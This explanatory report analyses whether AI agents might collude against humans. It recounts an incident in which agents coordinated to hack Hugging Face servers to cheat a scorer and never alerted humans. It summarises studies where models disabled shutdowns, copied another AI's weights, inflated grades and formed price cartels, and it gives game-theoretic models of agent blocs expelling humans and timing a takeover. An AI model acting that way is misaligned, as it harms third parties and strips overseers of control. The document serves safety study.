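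The agents broke into Hugging Face, an unrelated company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about the scorer. They used login credentials that somebody had left exposed on the internet, then found weaknesses in the company's systems and gained control of some of its servers. About 700 agents took part, or 688 according to *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Qubit. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

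The scorer the agents expected did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had.

These numbers don't measure how likely a typical copy would be to join, because only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched ever found the board, and most of those were already trying to cheat. Anderson made the same point and suggested that these agents may have followed their peers so readily because the peers' example helped justify what they were already doing.

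### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues had an AI system identify the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the agent's task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login credentials | 66 |
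| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

They did not have time to check the sorting in detail. Taken at face value, it suggests that nearly every agent joined for something that could raise its own score, and that about a fifth also joined to help others. Sixty-six agents joined to get generally useful equipment, which is a small real example of instrumental convergence.

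Agents that ran experiments to help the others risked breaking their own runs. The experiments tested things like how the scorer worked and whether a target program could be swapped. Coordinators appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little of their budget left. One volunteer tried to force its own system to restart and never came back. Another promised to take part in an experiment, then asked for a two-hour delay. A third agent reminded the volunteer that it had no score left to lose, because it had already seen its flag by illegitimate means, and that the result could save hundreds. In its private reasoning, the volunteer admitted that its gut was against throwing away its remaining budget, but it apparently went ahead, citing fairness and the total benefit.

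These sacrifices require less generosity than they appear to. For example, a volunteer might think that it has a 2% chance of passing, which the experiment would eliminate, and that the result would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. It would give up 0.02 expected passes and the others would gain 3, so it should volunteer if it values another agent's success at more than 1/150 of its own. Agents that still had something to lose were more careful. One had invented a way for agents to report on the scorer after submitting their work. Minutes before its own submission, it dropped the more ambitious version it had planned because it judged that the risk to its task outweighed the benefit.

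The agents also got in each other's way. Some overwrote shared files or ignored requests to wait. On 13 July one apologised for mistakenly posting under another's name, and the agents began signing important messages cryptographically so readers could check that two messages came from the same sender.

### Whether any objected

Many agents recognised that they were doing something wrong, and a few acted on it. One judged that another agent's activity on Hugging Face was malicious and stayed out. OpenAI reported that others refused to join after seeing that agents on the board were breaking into servers, and that some took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. When one agent asked on the board whether it might email a dataset's owner from a hijacked account, another told it not to because that would manipulate a real person, and the first agent obeyed. More often, agents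 carried on despite their objections. One that had decided it should not harm a company outside its task went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Another reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

None of the agents alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the agents' transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered it. Some thought reporting was not their task, and some saw no way to do it, though they did not look for one. Others posted their concerns on the message board, as if that were the right place to report them. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the activity on 19 July, and the company connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

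The incident is worrying for the wider question of an anti-human bloc because the agents found one another and agreed on a plan within hours, although they were not supposed to communicate. But it barely tested their loyalty, because nobody had offered a reward for informing on the group or set up an obvious way to do so. Wijk and colleagues also found little reasoning about how to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks. The agents wanted information, which all of them could use at once, so they never had to divide money or power, where indexical goals would have set them against each other.

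### Why they helped one another

OpenAI attributes this behaviour to training some agents to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them on shared tasks. It believes the research model generalised from this to settings where communication was off limits. It found rare cases during training in which agents without communication tools had set up side channels, and severe cases became more common over a training run that contributed to the model. The agents also obeyed assignments and deadlines from strangers, which resembles the behaviour of subagents trained to take orders from a coordinating agent. But nobody has published a comparison with a similar model that lacked this training, and METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose.

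If this explanation is right, the agents would have deferred to any agent whose messages looked like orders, so their similarity did not cause the cooperation. Developers could also address the problem, and OpenAI says it is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Anderson notes that Anthropic's agents have also coordinated without permission. In cybersecurity tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, copies of Claude Mythos 5 used public code repositories to work with agents in other test runs. Anderson considers that case less serious. He says it would help to know whether Anthropic trains subagents in the same way, since a side effect of that training would worry him less than a strategy that models had learned because it earns reward.

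Copies might also treat one another as parts of a single self. The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", and those with identical tasks formed teams with their duplicates. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a duplicate with a much larger budget so the work could continue after its own run ended. That makes sense if its goal was for any copy, including itself, to solve the task. Most of the other evidence suggests that the agents saw one another as separate. They kept their own names and mailboxes, and they described their sacrifices as altruistic or as helping "peers", which implies helping someone else. The volunteer that hesitated was clearly thinking about losing its own run.

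In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thought the agents were doing strange "decision-theoretic" things that nobody had trained into them. But the agents that made the sacrifices described above mentioned a promise, fairness and the number of agents that would benefit. Those reasons differ from the twin argument, in which an agent cooperates because its copies will choose as it does.

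The simplest explanation is that the agents faced the same problem. One agent's pass did not hurt the others' chances, so their goals were divergent at most, and a trick that worked on one task would probably work on all of them. This explains why the 97 agents wanted to know about the scorer, and it fits how little the agents tried to live off others' work. It also fits Qubit's view that the incident resulted from human design errors, models trained never to give up and a false belief that spread through the group, rather than from a machine conspiracy. A shared problem explains less well why agents with no hope of passing kept working for the rest. That seems to require some concern for other agents or some trained habit of following their orders, and the transcripts do not clearly separate the two.

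The setting made a large difference, whichever explanation is right. In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT.

People making safety arguments often look for a model with a hidden goal that it pursues everywhere. Anderson warns that the July agents may have had no such goal, and that they turned together because they were in the same situation and read the same messages. He expects groups' goals to tend to become more ambitious, since agents with large plans have more reason to recruit others, but he concedes that this group stuck to cheating on a test. He recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model, preferably from a different family. Wijk and colleagues could not do this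 because they had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read in six days. They relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

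## How agents from different developers treat one another

Anderson's advice to monitor a group of agents with a model from another family depends on the monitor reporting what it sees. (A model family is one developer's models that share a lineage, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini.) Norden would depend on the same thing if it bought its purchasing agent from one developer and its auditing agent from another. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that models sometimes protect another AI without being told to, even though Premise 2 seems to imply that agents built by rivals have no reason to protect each other. The experiments also suggest that some models treat their own family better than other families.

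### Protecting another AI from shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) gave leading models routine jobs at OpenBrain, a fictional company. The model being tested, called the critic, either graded another AI's work or managed the server that held that AI's weights, the numbers that make up a model. If the critic did the job honestly, the company would shut the other AI down. The critic learned about the other AI, and how well the two had worked together, from files it read during the job, and nobody asked it to protect the other AI.

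Every model protected the other AI in some runs. The critic models inflated its marks, disabled its shutdown, copied it to another server, or did the job properly only when they thought people were watching. In the Fortune article *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Kahn (2026) reported the highest rates for Google's two models.

| Model | What it did | Circumstances | Share of trials |
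|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Disabled the other AI's shutdown | The two had worked well together | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Copied the other AI to another server | The condition with the highest rate | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Disabled its own shutdown | Another AI was present | 31% on average |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Disabled its own shutdown | No other AI was present | 1% |

The critics also protected AIs that had been uncooperative in the past, though less often. How much less often is uncertain, because press accounts disagree on such figures. Rambler's *ИИ-модели без команды начали защищать друг друга от отключения*, a Russian news report, put Gemini 3 Flash's rate at about 15% when the other AI was not a partner.

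Models from different companies also differed in how they resisted. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, mostly used deception, according to tportal's Croatian report *AI agenti nisu neutralni*. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the job openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other AI deserved an appeal. An open refusal is also disobedience, but people know that the job isn't done. Kahn suggested that Claude's attitude may come from Anthropic's written principles for it, which include a commitment to try to preserve the weights of retired Claude models, although they don't tell Claude to protect other AIs.

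The team first published results for seven models from six companies, and the version listed by the International Conference on Machine Learning added Claude Opus 4.5. Some news outlets, including News Anyway in *AI Models Are Now Lying, Cheating, and Stealing* (2026), reported that the work appeared in the journal Science instead.

### Whether the models meant it

One objection is that the models were role-playing. Critics quoted in Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) suggested that they may have recognised a simulation. The company's name, OpenBrain, could have helped them, since the leading AI company in AI 2027 has the same name. John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai told Axios that he wasn't surprised, because models learn from human writing and people protect one another by default. Yujin Potter answered that her team had never claimed the models had a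 real motive to protect their peers; the term "peer-preservation" describes an outcome.

A second objection is that the prompts may have encouraged the behavior. Google DeepMind researchers reported in March 2026 that earlier cases of models scheming to avoid their own shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without such language, the scheming almost disappeared. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the peer-preservation work, told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. But the files the critic read included a score out of 10 for the trust between it and the other AI, which could itself suggest how a loyal colleague should behave.

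The team also ran a version of the test in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, software that companies use to run real agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied the other AI's weights. This makes it less likely that the behaviour depends on a laboratory set-up, though the situation was invented.

Other researchers repeated the experiment with five of the models. They confirmed that critics protect trusted AIs more than untrusted ones, but Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points. Potter's team re-ran that model with its original set-up and also got different results, possibly because Google had changed the service. The 99.7% figure may therefore no longer describe the model that customers use.

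The same researchers then replaced the AI with a human employee who would be fired for a low mark. In the four models they tested, the rates of misconduct on behalf of humans and AIs did not differ significantly. This matters for premise 2 because it suggests the critics were reluctant to get any colleague removed, human or AI. An agent with that reluctance might also hesitate to help push humans out.

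Researchers at the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford have since studied groups of agents using 17 models, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026). The agents had no task that a shutdown would interrupt, only an instruction to explore their surroundings. They sabotaged another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% of control runs. Sabotage was more common when more agents took part and when the shutdown seemed more final, and less common when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger. An explicit ban reduced sabotage but did not eliminate it. Giving the agents an unrelated task almost eliminated it, and describing shutdowns as routine also reduced it considerably, so the tendency seems to depend heavily on what else the agents have to do.

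### Helping an agent and joining it

The critics in these tests got nothing for protecting the other AI, whereas a member of an anti-human bloc would expect a share of what the bloc takes. The protected AI also did nothing in return, since the critic knew it only through files. These results are therefore weak evidence that agents would organise against humans.

Reluctance to report another AI could still help a misaligned agent that does have such plans. Suppose Norden's purchasing agent gains 10 units from a fraud if Norden doesn't find out, and loses 20 if it does. The fraud is worth attempting only if the chance of discovery is below one third, so an auditor that catches nine frauds in ten would easily deter it. If the auditor covers for the agent in a share f of the cases it notices, the chance of discovery falls to 0.9 × (1 − f), which stays above one third until f reaches about 63%.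 An auditor that covered up as often as the Stuttgart and Oxford agents sabotaged shutdowns would still deter the fraud, but one that covered up as often as Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a trusted partner would not.

These rates measure how often agents prevented shutdowns, and an auditor might be more willing to report a fraud than to delete an agent it works with. But the example shows how an auditor can remove a check that premise 3 relies on, even if it wants nothing for itself. Norden could reduce the risk by not telling the auditor what happens to agents that fail.

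### Which family a model favours

Potter and colleagues compared AIs by their history with the critic. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (November 2026) tested whether models also care who built the other AI. They define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for its own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm another being that may have a welfare. The tests measure only whether a model acts as if it had welfare regard, so they don't depend on whether it actually does, which is contested.

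The researchers, who worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In seven settings, each model encountered recipients from all five families, labelled with their identities. The table describes four of the roles the models played.

| Role | Situation | Which models helped |
|---|---|---|
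| Manager | A subagent receives hostile comments on its code | Claude comforted it most often; Grok almost never did |
| Coworker | Another agent can't run its jobs unless the tested model gives up places in a queue | Grok gave up places most readily, then GPT |
| Peer | An agent on a shared message channel is struggling with a proof | Kimi comforted it most often; Gemini offered practical help most often, in 29% of sessions |
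| Researcher | A user wants an experiment that could be bad for the model it studies | Claude raised the most concerns and added the most protections; Gemini did almost nothing |

Claude showed regard in 38% of cases across the seven settings, and the other models did so in 27% to 32%. No model was consistently kind. GPT rarely comforted anybody but was relatively willing to share resources, while Claude showed the opposite pattern.

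A model's average rate of showing regard to its own family differed from its rate toward other families by up to 13 percentage points. Claude showed regard to Claude models in 48% of cases and to other models in 36%. It favoured its own family in five of the seven settings, although one of these gaps disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. Gemini also favoured its own family, mainly when acting as a manager or a peer. Grok treated other Grok models worse than it treated models from other families. Together, the five models gave the most help to Gemini and the least to Grok.

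Part of this favouritism may have been a reaction to the other agent's name. In one setting, Claude had resources that another agent wanted. Cassel and colleagues sometimes told Claude that GPT-5.5 was Opus 4.8, and sometimes that Opus 4.8 was GPT-5.5. Claude gave resources to the GPT agent labelled as Claude 51% of the time, and to the Claude agent labelled as GPT 15% of the time. Only the label had a significant effect, not the actual model behind it.

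Claude seldom gave the other agent's identity as its reason. When the other agent was labeled as a Claude model, Claude usually said that sharing was efficient. When the label named another model family, Claude usually said that it had to focus on its own task. It rated the Claude and GPT agents as about equally capable, at roughly 75 out of 100. In a wider check, another copy of Claude reviewed 510 transcripts of Claude's dealings with other Claude models. It judged that Claude admitted to being influenced by the other model's identity in about 10% of them, denied it in about 3%, and never mentioned it in most. The transcripts contained only summaries of Claude's reasoning, so the real number of admissions could be higher.

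Favouritism based on labels is a weak basis for a bloc, because anyone can claim a label. If the timber yard's selling agent ran on Claude and favoured other Claude agents, Norden's GPT agent could call itself Claude to get the oak. Companies could also hide labels from their auditing agents, which might reduce favouritism without any change in training. Agents that found a reliable way to recognise their own model family would be harder to fool.

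The tested agents tried to deceive one another. In the queue test, Kimi refused to help a Gemini agent, which then used a forged system message to tell Kimi that the simulation was over and that it should cancel its jobs. Models that received such messages generally recognised that the other agent had sent them.

### What limits the kindness

Claude's regard for other agents depended heavily on its instructions. When agents shared software-testing capacity, Claude's rate of sharing was close to the maximum if its role description made it responsible for everybody's results, and close to the minimum if the description made it responsible for its own service's backlog. Principals can therefore make their agents much less generous to each other by describing the job differently. This supports the argument that rivalry would keep agents from uniting, as long as the agents obey. As with other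 conflicts that agents inherit from their principals, though, it may not restrain an agent that has stopped obeying.

Claude also helped less when helping required a larger sacrifice. When it monitored conversations between agents and could step in against abuse, it always did so if fewer than three other conversations would go unchecked as a result, but it intervened less as that number rose. An agent that helps only when it gives up little by doing so is unlikely to take a large risk for another agent, such as joining a bloc.

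Cassel and colleagues also summarise experiments in which models treated AIs worse than they treated humans, or fought them. Xie and colleagues (2024) had models play trust games, in which a player sends money to a partner who may return some of it. Most models sent less to AI partners than to humans. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) simulated agents competing for scarce resources. Claude models mostly shared, while OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked other agents in 83% of trials and Google's Gemini 2.5 models did so in 50%. But Kundu and colleagues (2026) found that models cooperated more readily with a model they believed to be very similar to themselves, which they could infer from a shared model-family name.

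Cassel and colleagues did not show that regard for other agents leads to collusion, and they presented their results as an open question for safety. Their tests mostly involved two agents at a time. The models may have behaved well because they suspected a test, although they mentioned this suspicion in fewer than 1% of transcripts. A model that comforts a struggling agent may only be copying good manners.

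The tests in which models act as researchers come closest to a conflict between helping an AI and obeying a human. Claude refused 98% of requests to train a model in a way that would compromise that model's reports about its own welfare. But the researchers saw no model covertly sabotage an experiment, and models almost never refused the work that the researchers thought most valuable for safety. They do cite an Anthropic test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged research that would have removed another model's ability to withdraw consent. The testers had first inserted concerns about the other model's welfare into Gemini's own response, so the result shows what Gemini may do once it has such concerns, but is little evidence of how often it would develop them on its own.

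### One bloc or several

If families did favour their own, agents might form several blocs instead of one. In the worked example with three agents, any two could exclude humans without the third's help and keep more for themselves. If two ran on Claude and the third on Gemini, the Claude agents might leave the Gemini agent out. Humans would lose their 40 units whether the bloc had two agents or three.

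If a bloc of agents favours its own members over a Gemini agent, humans benefit only if the Gemini agent fights back or warns them. Favouritism makes that more likely because it gives some agents a grievance against the others. The bloc could avoid this by offering the outsider a fair share.

The favouritism in these tests is also far from hostility, since Claude still helped other families' models about a third of the time. Premise 2 holds only if agents would give up their own gains to stop a rival from gaining. Agents that prefer their own family can still reach a deal with agents from other families, although the results don't show that they would look for one.

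### Cartels of mixed models

Price-fixing is a better test than kindness of whether agents would form a bloc, because the agents gain together at someone else's expense. The Claude sellers in Anthropic's pricing games began colluding almost immediately, but they were copies of one another. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that agents running on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level on their own. Apparently harmless changes in the wording of their instructions could alter those prices substantially. The agents' worry about starting a price war partly explained these results.

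Lech Mazur's *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a simulated auction with models from every major developer. The agents had an optional chat channel, and nothing in their instructions suggested collusion. The models repeatedly used the channel to form cartels and set minimum prices. One seller proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round and said the price would hold if nobody undercut it.

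The instructions pushed the agents towards profit by giving each one the single goal of maximising its total profit and describing it purely as an execution algorithm, which left little room for concern about the law or buyers. As in Anthropic's pricing games, the cartels also served the people the agents worked for. Mazur's result therefore shows that agents don't need to share a developer to be willing to collude, but not that agents of different families would turn on the people they work for.

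In Vending-Bench Arena, the business competition in which Claude formed illegal cartels, one model reportedly proposed collusion and another refused. A single refusal can destroy a price cartel. In the earlier example, three sellers each have a cost of 10 and charge 14. If one refuses to collude and charges 13, it gets all 30 customers and makes 90 per round, while the other two make nothing until they cut their prices too. An agent that refuses to collude protects buyers without reporting anyone or taking any risk.

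Refusing to join an anti-human bloc has no such automatic effect. The two Claude agents in the example can go ahead without the Gemini agent. A price cartel works only if nearly every seller takes part, whereas a bloc needs only enough members to win. Drexler's table reflects this difference by listing the need for everyone to join among the conditions that make collusion harder. Experiments on cartels may therefore make mixed groups of agents look safer than they are.

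Variety among agents seems to reduce price-fixing even when none of them refuses on principle. Keppo and colleagues (2025) found less collusion among more varied agents. Differences in patience could be one reason. When three sellers fix prices, a seller gains by undercutting if it values each round's profit at less than two thirds of the previous round's. Two sellers that value it at 90% would keep to the agreement, but a third that values it at 60% would undercut them.

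The two patient sellers could save the cartel by offering the third a larger share. With 14 of the 30 customers, the third would make 56 per round, worth 140 to it, which is more than the 120 or so it could make once by undercutting. The others would keep eight customers each and make 32 per round, worth 320 to them, which is much better than a price war. In general, a seller with patience δ keeps to the deal if it gets at least a share 1 − δ of the profit, so a cartel is possible whenever these minimum shares add up to no more than 1. For a given number of sellers, that depends only on their average patience, not on how much they differ.

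In this model, variety among agents prevents collusion only when they must split customers equally or can't discuss an uneven split. Sellers that see only each other's prices may struggle to arrange one, but sellers with a chat channel like the one in Mazur's auction could negotiate one. The less patient seller would then depend on the others to keep sending it more than an equal share of customers.

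## Fear of betrayal once humans are excluded

A seller whose cartel stops giving it a fair share can go back to cutting prices, but a member of an anti-human bloc might have no such remedy. Once humans had lost their resources, the agent's partners could turn on it and take its share, with nobody left to help it. An agent that foresees this has a selfish reason not to exclude humans. Fear of betrayal is a better defence of premise 2 than rivalry, because it can apply even to agents with the same developer and very similar goals.

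### A model of who expels whom

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin worked out when this fear holds a group together in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). They had in mind regimes where no court can enforce a deal among the people in power. In their model, each player has some amount of power, and the players compete for a prize under these rules:

- Any group with more than half the power of everyone still in the game can expel the rest, who never return.
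- Promises don't bind, so the members of a winning group can expel one another later.
- When the expulsions stop, the survivors divide the prize in proportion to their power.

Each player wants to survive, and it wants the survivors' total power to be as small as possible so that its own share is larger.

A coalition is self-enforcing if no subgroup with more than half the group's power would gain by expelling the rest. A subgroup gains only if it is itself self-enforcing, so finding these coalitions starts with the smallest groups. A pair with unequal power is never self-enforcing, because the stronger member can expel the weaker. Three players of unequal power are self-enforcing if the strongest has less power than the other two combined. Any two of them could expel the third, but the stronger of the two would then expel the weaker, so the weaker refuses. The model predicts that, among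 the self-enforcing coalitions with more than half of all the power, the one with the least total power will form.

For AI agents, power could mean computing capacity, money, weapons or control of infrastructure. Suppose agent A has 5 units of power, agent B has 4, and humans, counted as one player, have 3. A and B together hold 9 of the 12 units and could expel the humans. But A would then have 5 of the remaining 9 units and could expel B, so B refuses. Humans can't safely team up with either agent, because that agent could then expel them. Nobody expels anybody, and humans keep their quarter of the prize even though neither agent cares about them.

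If a third agent, C, joins with a power of 3 and the humans' power falls to 0.5, the agents can expel the humans. The three agents would then be in the same position as A, B and the humans were before, with C in the humans' place. No pair among them would last, so they have nothing to fear from one another and they expel the humans.

If humans have 1.5 units instead, B, C and the humans hold 8.5 of the 13.5 units and can expel A. This group is self-enforcing because B's 4 units are fewer than the 4.5 that C and the humans hold together. B and C both prefer it to a bloc of the three agents, since B's share of the prize rises from 33% to 47% and C's from 25% to 35%. The humans get 18%. If the humans had only 0.5 units, the group would not be self-enforcing, because B could expel C and the humans once A was gone.

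The same rules give the outcome for any amount of human power against these three agents, leaving aside exact ties.

| Humans' power, against agents of 5, 4 and 3 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | The three agents expel the humans |
| Between 1 and 5 | B, C and the humans expel A |
| Between 5 and 12 | The three agents expel the humans |
| Above 12 | The humans can expel all the agents |

In the third row, humans have a power of 6, more than any single agent. B and C could still join them against A, but each would get a smaller share of the prize than in a bloc of the three agents, because the group with humans has a total power of 13 and the bloc has only 12. All three agents therefore prefer to unite against humans. Humans today are in the bottom row, and if agents keep gaining power, humans would pass through the third row before they reached the second. Fear of betrayal protects humans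 only while they have enough power to settle a fight between agents, and it can fail if they have so much power that all the agents prefer to exclude them.

Humans are also not a single player. In the case with agents of 5 and 4, the humans are safe while their 3 units stay together. If they split into two hostile camps with 1.5 each, the agents and either camp can expel the other camp, because players with 5, 4 and 1.5 form a self-enforcing coalition.

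The number of agents also matters. Among players of nearly equal power, groups of three last. Groups of four, five or six don't, because some three of their members can expel the others. Groups of seven last because no three members have a majority, and any group of four, five or six that expelled the rest would itself break up. The next size that lasts is fifteen. Adding one agent could therefore make a bloc safe or unsafe for its members.

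### Whether players see the betrayal coming

The model's players consider every later expulsion before agreeing to the first. Jandoc (2016), in *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, tested whether people do the same. In the experiment, 132 students at the University of Hawaii played repeatedly in groups of three, usually for $5, with powers of 20, 35 and 45. As with powers of 5, 4 and 3, the model predicts that any pair that expelled the third player would then break up, so all three should survive.

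All three players survived in only about 30% of the early games and 40% of the later ones. At first, most games ended with one player taking everything. When the weakest player proposed a pair with the middle player and the pair formed, the middle player then expelled the weakest 79% of the time. Many students with more power deliberately made such offers because enough weak players accepted them to make the gamble worthwhile. Players learned to refuse such offers with practice.

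In those games, the student with 45 units was in the humans' position, and the betrayal that followed came too late to help that student. Agents that overestimate their partners' loyalty could exclude humans in the same way and regret it. More capable agents would presumably make this mistake less often. But good foresight doesn't always favour humans. In the first and third rows of the table, it would lead agents to conclude that a bloc is safe.

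An agent that is clearly ahead may have trouble finding partners. In *Too Big to Prevail* (Ke, Morath and colleagues, 2021), one strong player and three equally weak ones competed for a prize. The strong player needed just one weak partner for a majority, while the weak players could win without the strong one only if all three joined together. In some games, players agreed on how to split the prize as they formed a coalition, and extra votes did not significantly hurt the strong player. In others, they formed the coalition first and then divided the prize by a vote that required more than two thirds of the coalition's votes. A strong player with more than twice a weak partner's votes could then take everything. Weak players avoided such a partner, and the strong player earned less on average than it would have with fewer votes.

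Ke and colleagues also let players say in advance how they meant to divide the prize, but this didn't solve the problem when the strong player was too strong. Likewise, an agent far ahead of its rivals might be unable to reassure them unless it could make its promises binding, for example by letting them inspect its program.

A participant in the online discussion *Why do they collude with each other* argued that an AI planning to break the law and lie to humans to seize power gives other AIs little reason to believe its promises. Another participant replied that AIs would try to arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, so they would not need to rely on promises. The second participant conceded that a coordinated takeover would be meaningfully less likely if such arrangements turned out to be very difficult.

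The agents with 5, 4 and 3 show that the arrangement can exist. None of them has promised anything, and each is safe because the other two need it. But agents won't necessarily have such a balance. With two agents of 5 and 4, no bloc is safe for B.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* suggests that AIs might not need to negotiate. It compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that, if the police question them separately, they give the same details of a false alibi without having agreed on them. Conspiring this way would make the agents harder to catch, but it would not remove the fear of betrayal. The players in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model already predict one another perfectly, and B refuses to help A because it can predict what A will do next.

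### When power grows

In the 2008 model, the players' power never changes. In practice, an agent that took over human factories and data centres would become stronger, and its partners would have to ask whether it would still need them.

Jandoc studied players whose power grows with their winnings. In one example, four players have powers of 1, 1.5, 8 and 10, and in every round the winners add 3 units to their combined power. Suppose the humans are the player with 1. If the winners share the 3 units in proportion to their power, the strongest member of any winning group of fewer than four players can expel its partners. No player can therefore safely expel another, so the humans stay in the group.

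If the winners share equally, the three agents can safely expel the humans. After one round, the agents' power is 2.5, 9 and 11, so the strongest no longer has more than the other two combined. An equal split strengthens the weakest agent enough to protect it. This partly substitutes for a binding promise, at least if each agent can keep its share.

The result changes again if the losers survive and keep their power. The agents with 8 and 10 could then form a lasting pair by splitting the gains equally, which gives them 9.5 and 11.5. If the stronger agent betrayed its partner, it would face a combined 12: the partner's 9.5 plus the 2.5 that the two outsiders still have. Humans who kept a little power after their exclusion could thus make the bloc safer for its weaker member. If the losers survive but the winners share gains in proportion to power, the groups keep changing. The two weakest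 players join the agent with 8 until it overtakes the agent with 10, then switch sides. In that version, humans do fairly well as long as both of the strongest agents need their support.

Growth in one partner's power is more dangerous to the others when it is sudden or secret. *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics* (Luo, 2023) models a ruler who shares spoils with an opposition and sometimes gets a chance to grab more power, up to a fixed limit. The opposition can fight over the spoils when it gets the opportunity. Luo uses the model to explain why power-sharing agreements are fragile and risk conflict.

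Agents might face the same difficulty. Suppose A appears to have 5 units but has secretly built up 7.5, while B has 4, C has 3 and the humans have 0.9. A can't win alone against the others' combined 7.9. If B and C believe that A has only 5, they expect a bloc of three to be safe and help A expel the humans. A then has more than B and C combined and expels them too. B and C would have done better to keep the humans, whose 0.9 units were enough to stop A from winning.

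If humans have 0.5 units, A needs more than 7.5 units to expel B and C while the humans remain, and more than 7 once they are gone. Excluding the humans therefore adds to B's danger only if A might end up with between 7 and 7.5 units. Helping raises B's share from 32% to 33.3%, so it is a mistake if the chance of A landing in that range is more than about 4%. If B thought A equally likely to end up anywhere between 5 and 10 units, that chance would be 10%, and B should refuse.

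Uncertainty about growth can therefore extend the protection to humans who would otherwise be too weak to get any. But the calculation assumes that the humans would use all their power against A and that half a unit might decide the outcome. If A could jump from 5 units to 50, it wouldn't matter to B whether the humans were still there.

### When fighting destroys the prize

Expelling a player destroys nothing in the 2008 model, but a real fight is destructive. Fearon bases his argument for peaceful bargains on that destruction. A comment under *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* applies the same argument to AIs and humans.

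The same reasoning can make a bloc more stable, because the agents would also lose by fighting one another. In the example where A has 5, B has 4 and the humans have 3, B refused to join A because A would expel it afterwards. If A spares B, A keeps five ninths of the prize, so A gains by betraying B only if the fight destroys less than four ninths of the prize. If B can credibly threaten to destroy more than that, A has no incentive to betray it.

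Excluding the humans raises A's and B's shares of the prize by a third each, so both gain if fighting the humans destroys less than a quarter of it. The humans are in danger whenever they can destroy less than 25% of the prize and B can destroy more than 44%. Agents that run the power stations and data centres might well be able to damage one another far more than people could damage them. Under those conditions, two agents could still exclude the humans without trusting each other any more than before.

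### When goals enter the payoffs

Every player in the model wants a bigger share for itself, which is an indexical goal. Some agents might care more about what happens to the resources than about who holds them.

Suppose B values each unit A holds at a fraction w of a unit of its own, and places no value on what humans hold. If nobody is expelled, the outcome is worth 4 + 5w to B. If B helps A expel the humans and A then betrays B, A holds all 12 units, which are worth 12w to B. B is better off even after being betrayed if 12w is larger than 4 + 5w, that is, if w is above 4/7, or about 57%.

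Two copies of an agent that both want as many theorems as possible, no matter who proves them, have a w of 1 and don't need to fear each other. If B wanted only to keep itself running, or wanted staples while A wanted paperclips, w would be close to 0 and the fear of betrayal would apply in full. Different goals therefore help keep agents from uniting, but mainly because they make betrayal worse for the victim. An agent that values human interests for their own sake has a further reason to refuse to unite, which doesn't depend on what its partners might do.

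If models from rival developers have more in common than their instructions suggest, w could be fairly high even between a Claude agent and a GPT agent, but nobody has measured it. The tests in which Claude gave resources more readily to agents labelled as Claude don't settle the question, because Claude gave up little by sharing.

### The argument that agents would strike early

An argument from online discussions of AI risk assumes that every misaligned agent wants to use the whole world for its own goal, so each agent is a deadly threat to all the others, including new versions of itself. If a developer retrains a system that makes blue paperclips so that it makes red ones, the blue version gets nothing when the red version wins. An agent that waits grows stronger, but it also faces more rivals every month.

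The argument measures an agent's prospects at time t as

chance of final victory = P(t) / N(t)

P(t) is the chance that an attack on humans succeeds, and N(t) is the number of agents that would then fight over the world, each with the same chance of winning. Suppose P starts at 1% and doubles every year, while N starts at 1 and grows by half every year. After about 6.6 years, an attack is certain to succeed, N is about 15, and the agent's chance of final victory is about 7%. The agent attacks then, because further waiting only adds rivals.

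If the two growth rates are swapped, the agent's chance of success is 1% at the start and 0.75% a year later, so it should attack at once even though it will almost certainly fail. On this view, weak agents that improve slowly are the most likely to attack early, and humans would see a series of failed attacks long before any agent was strong enough to win.

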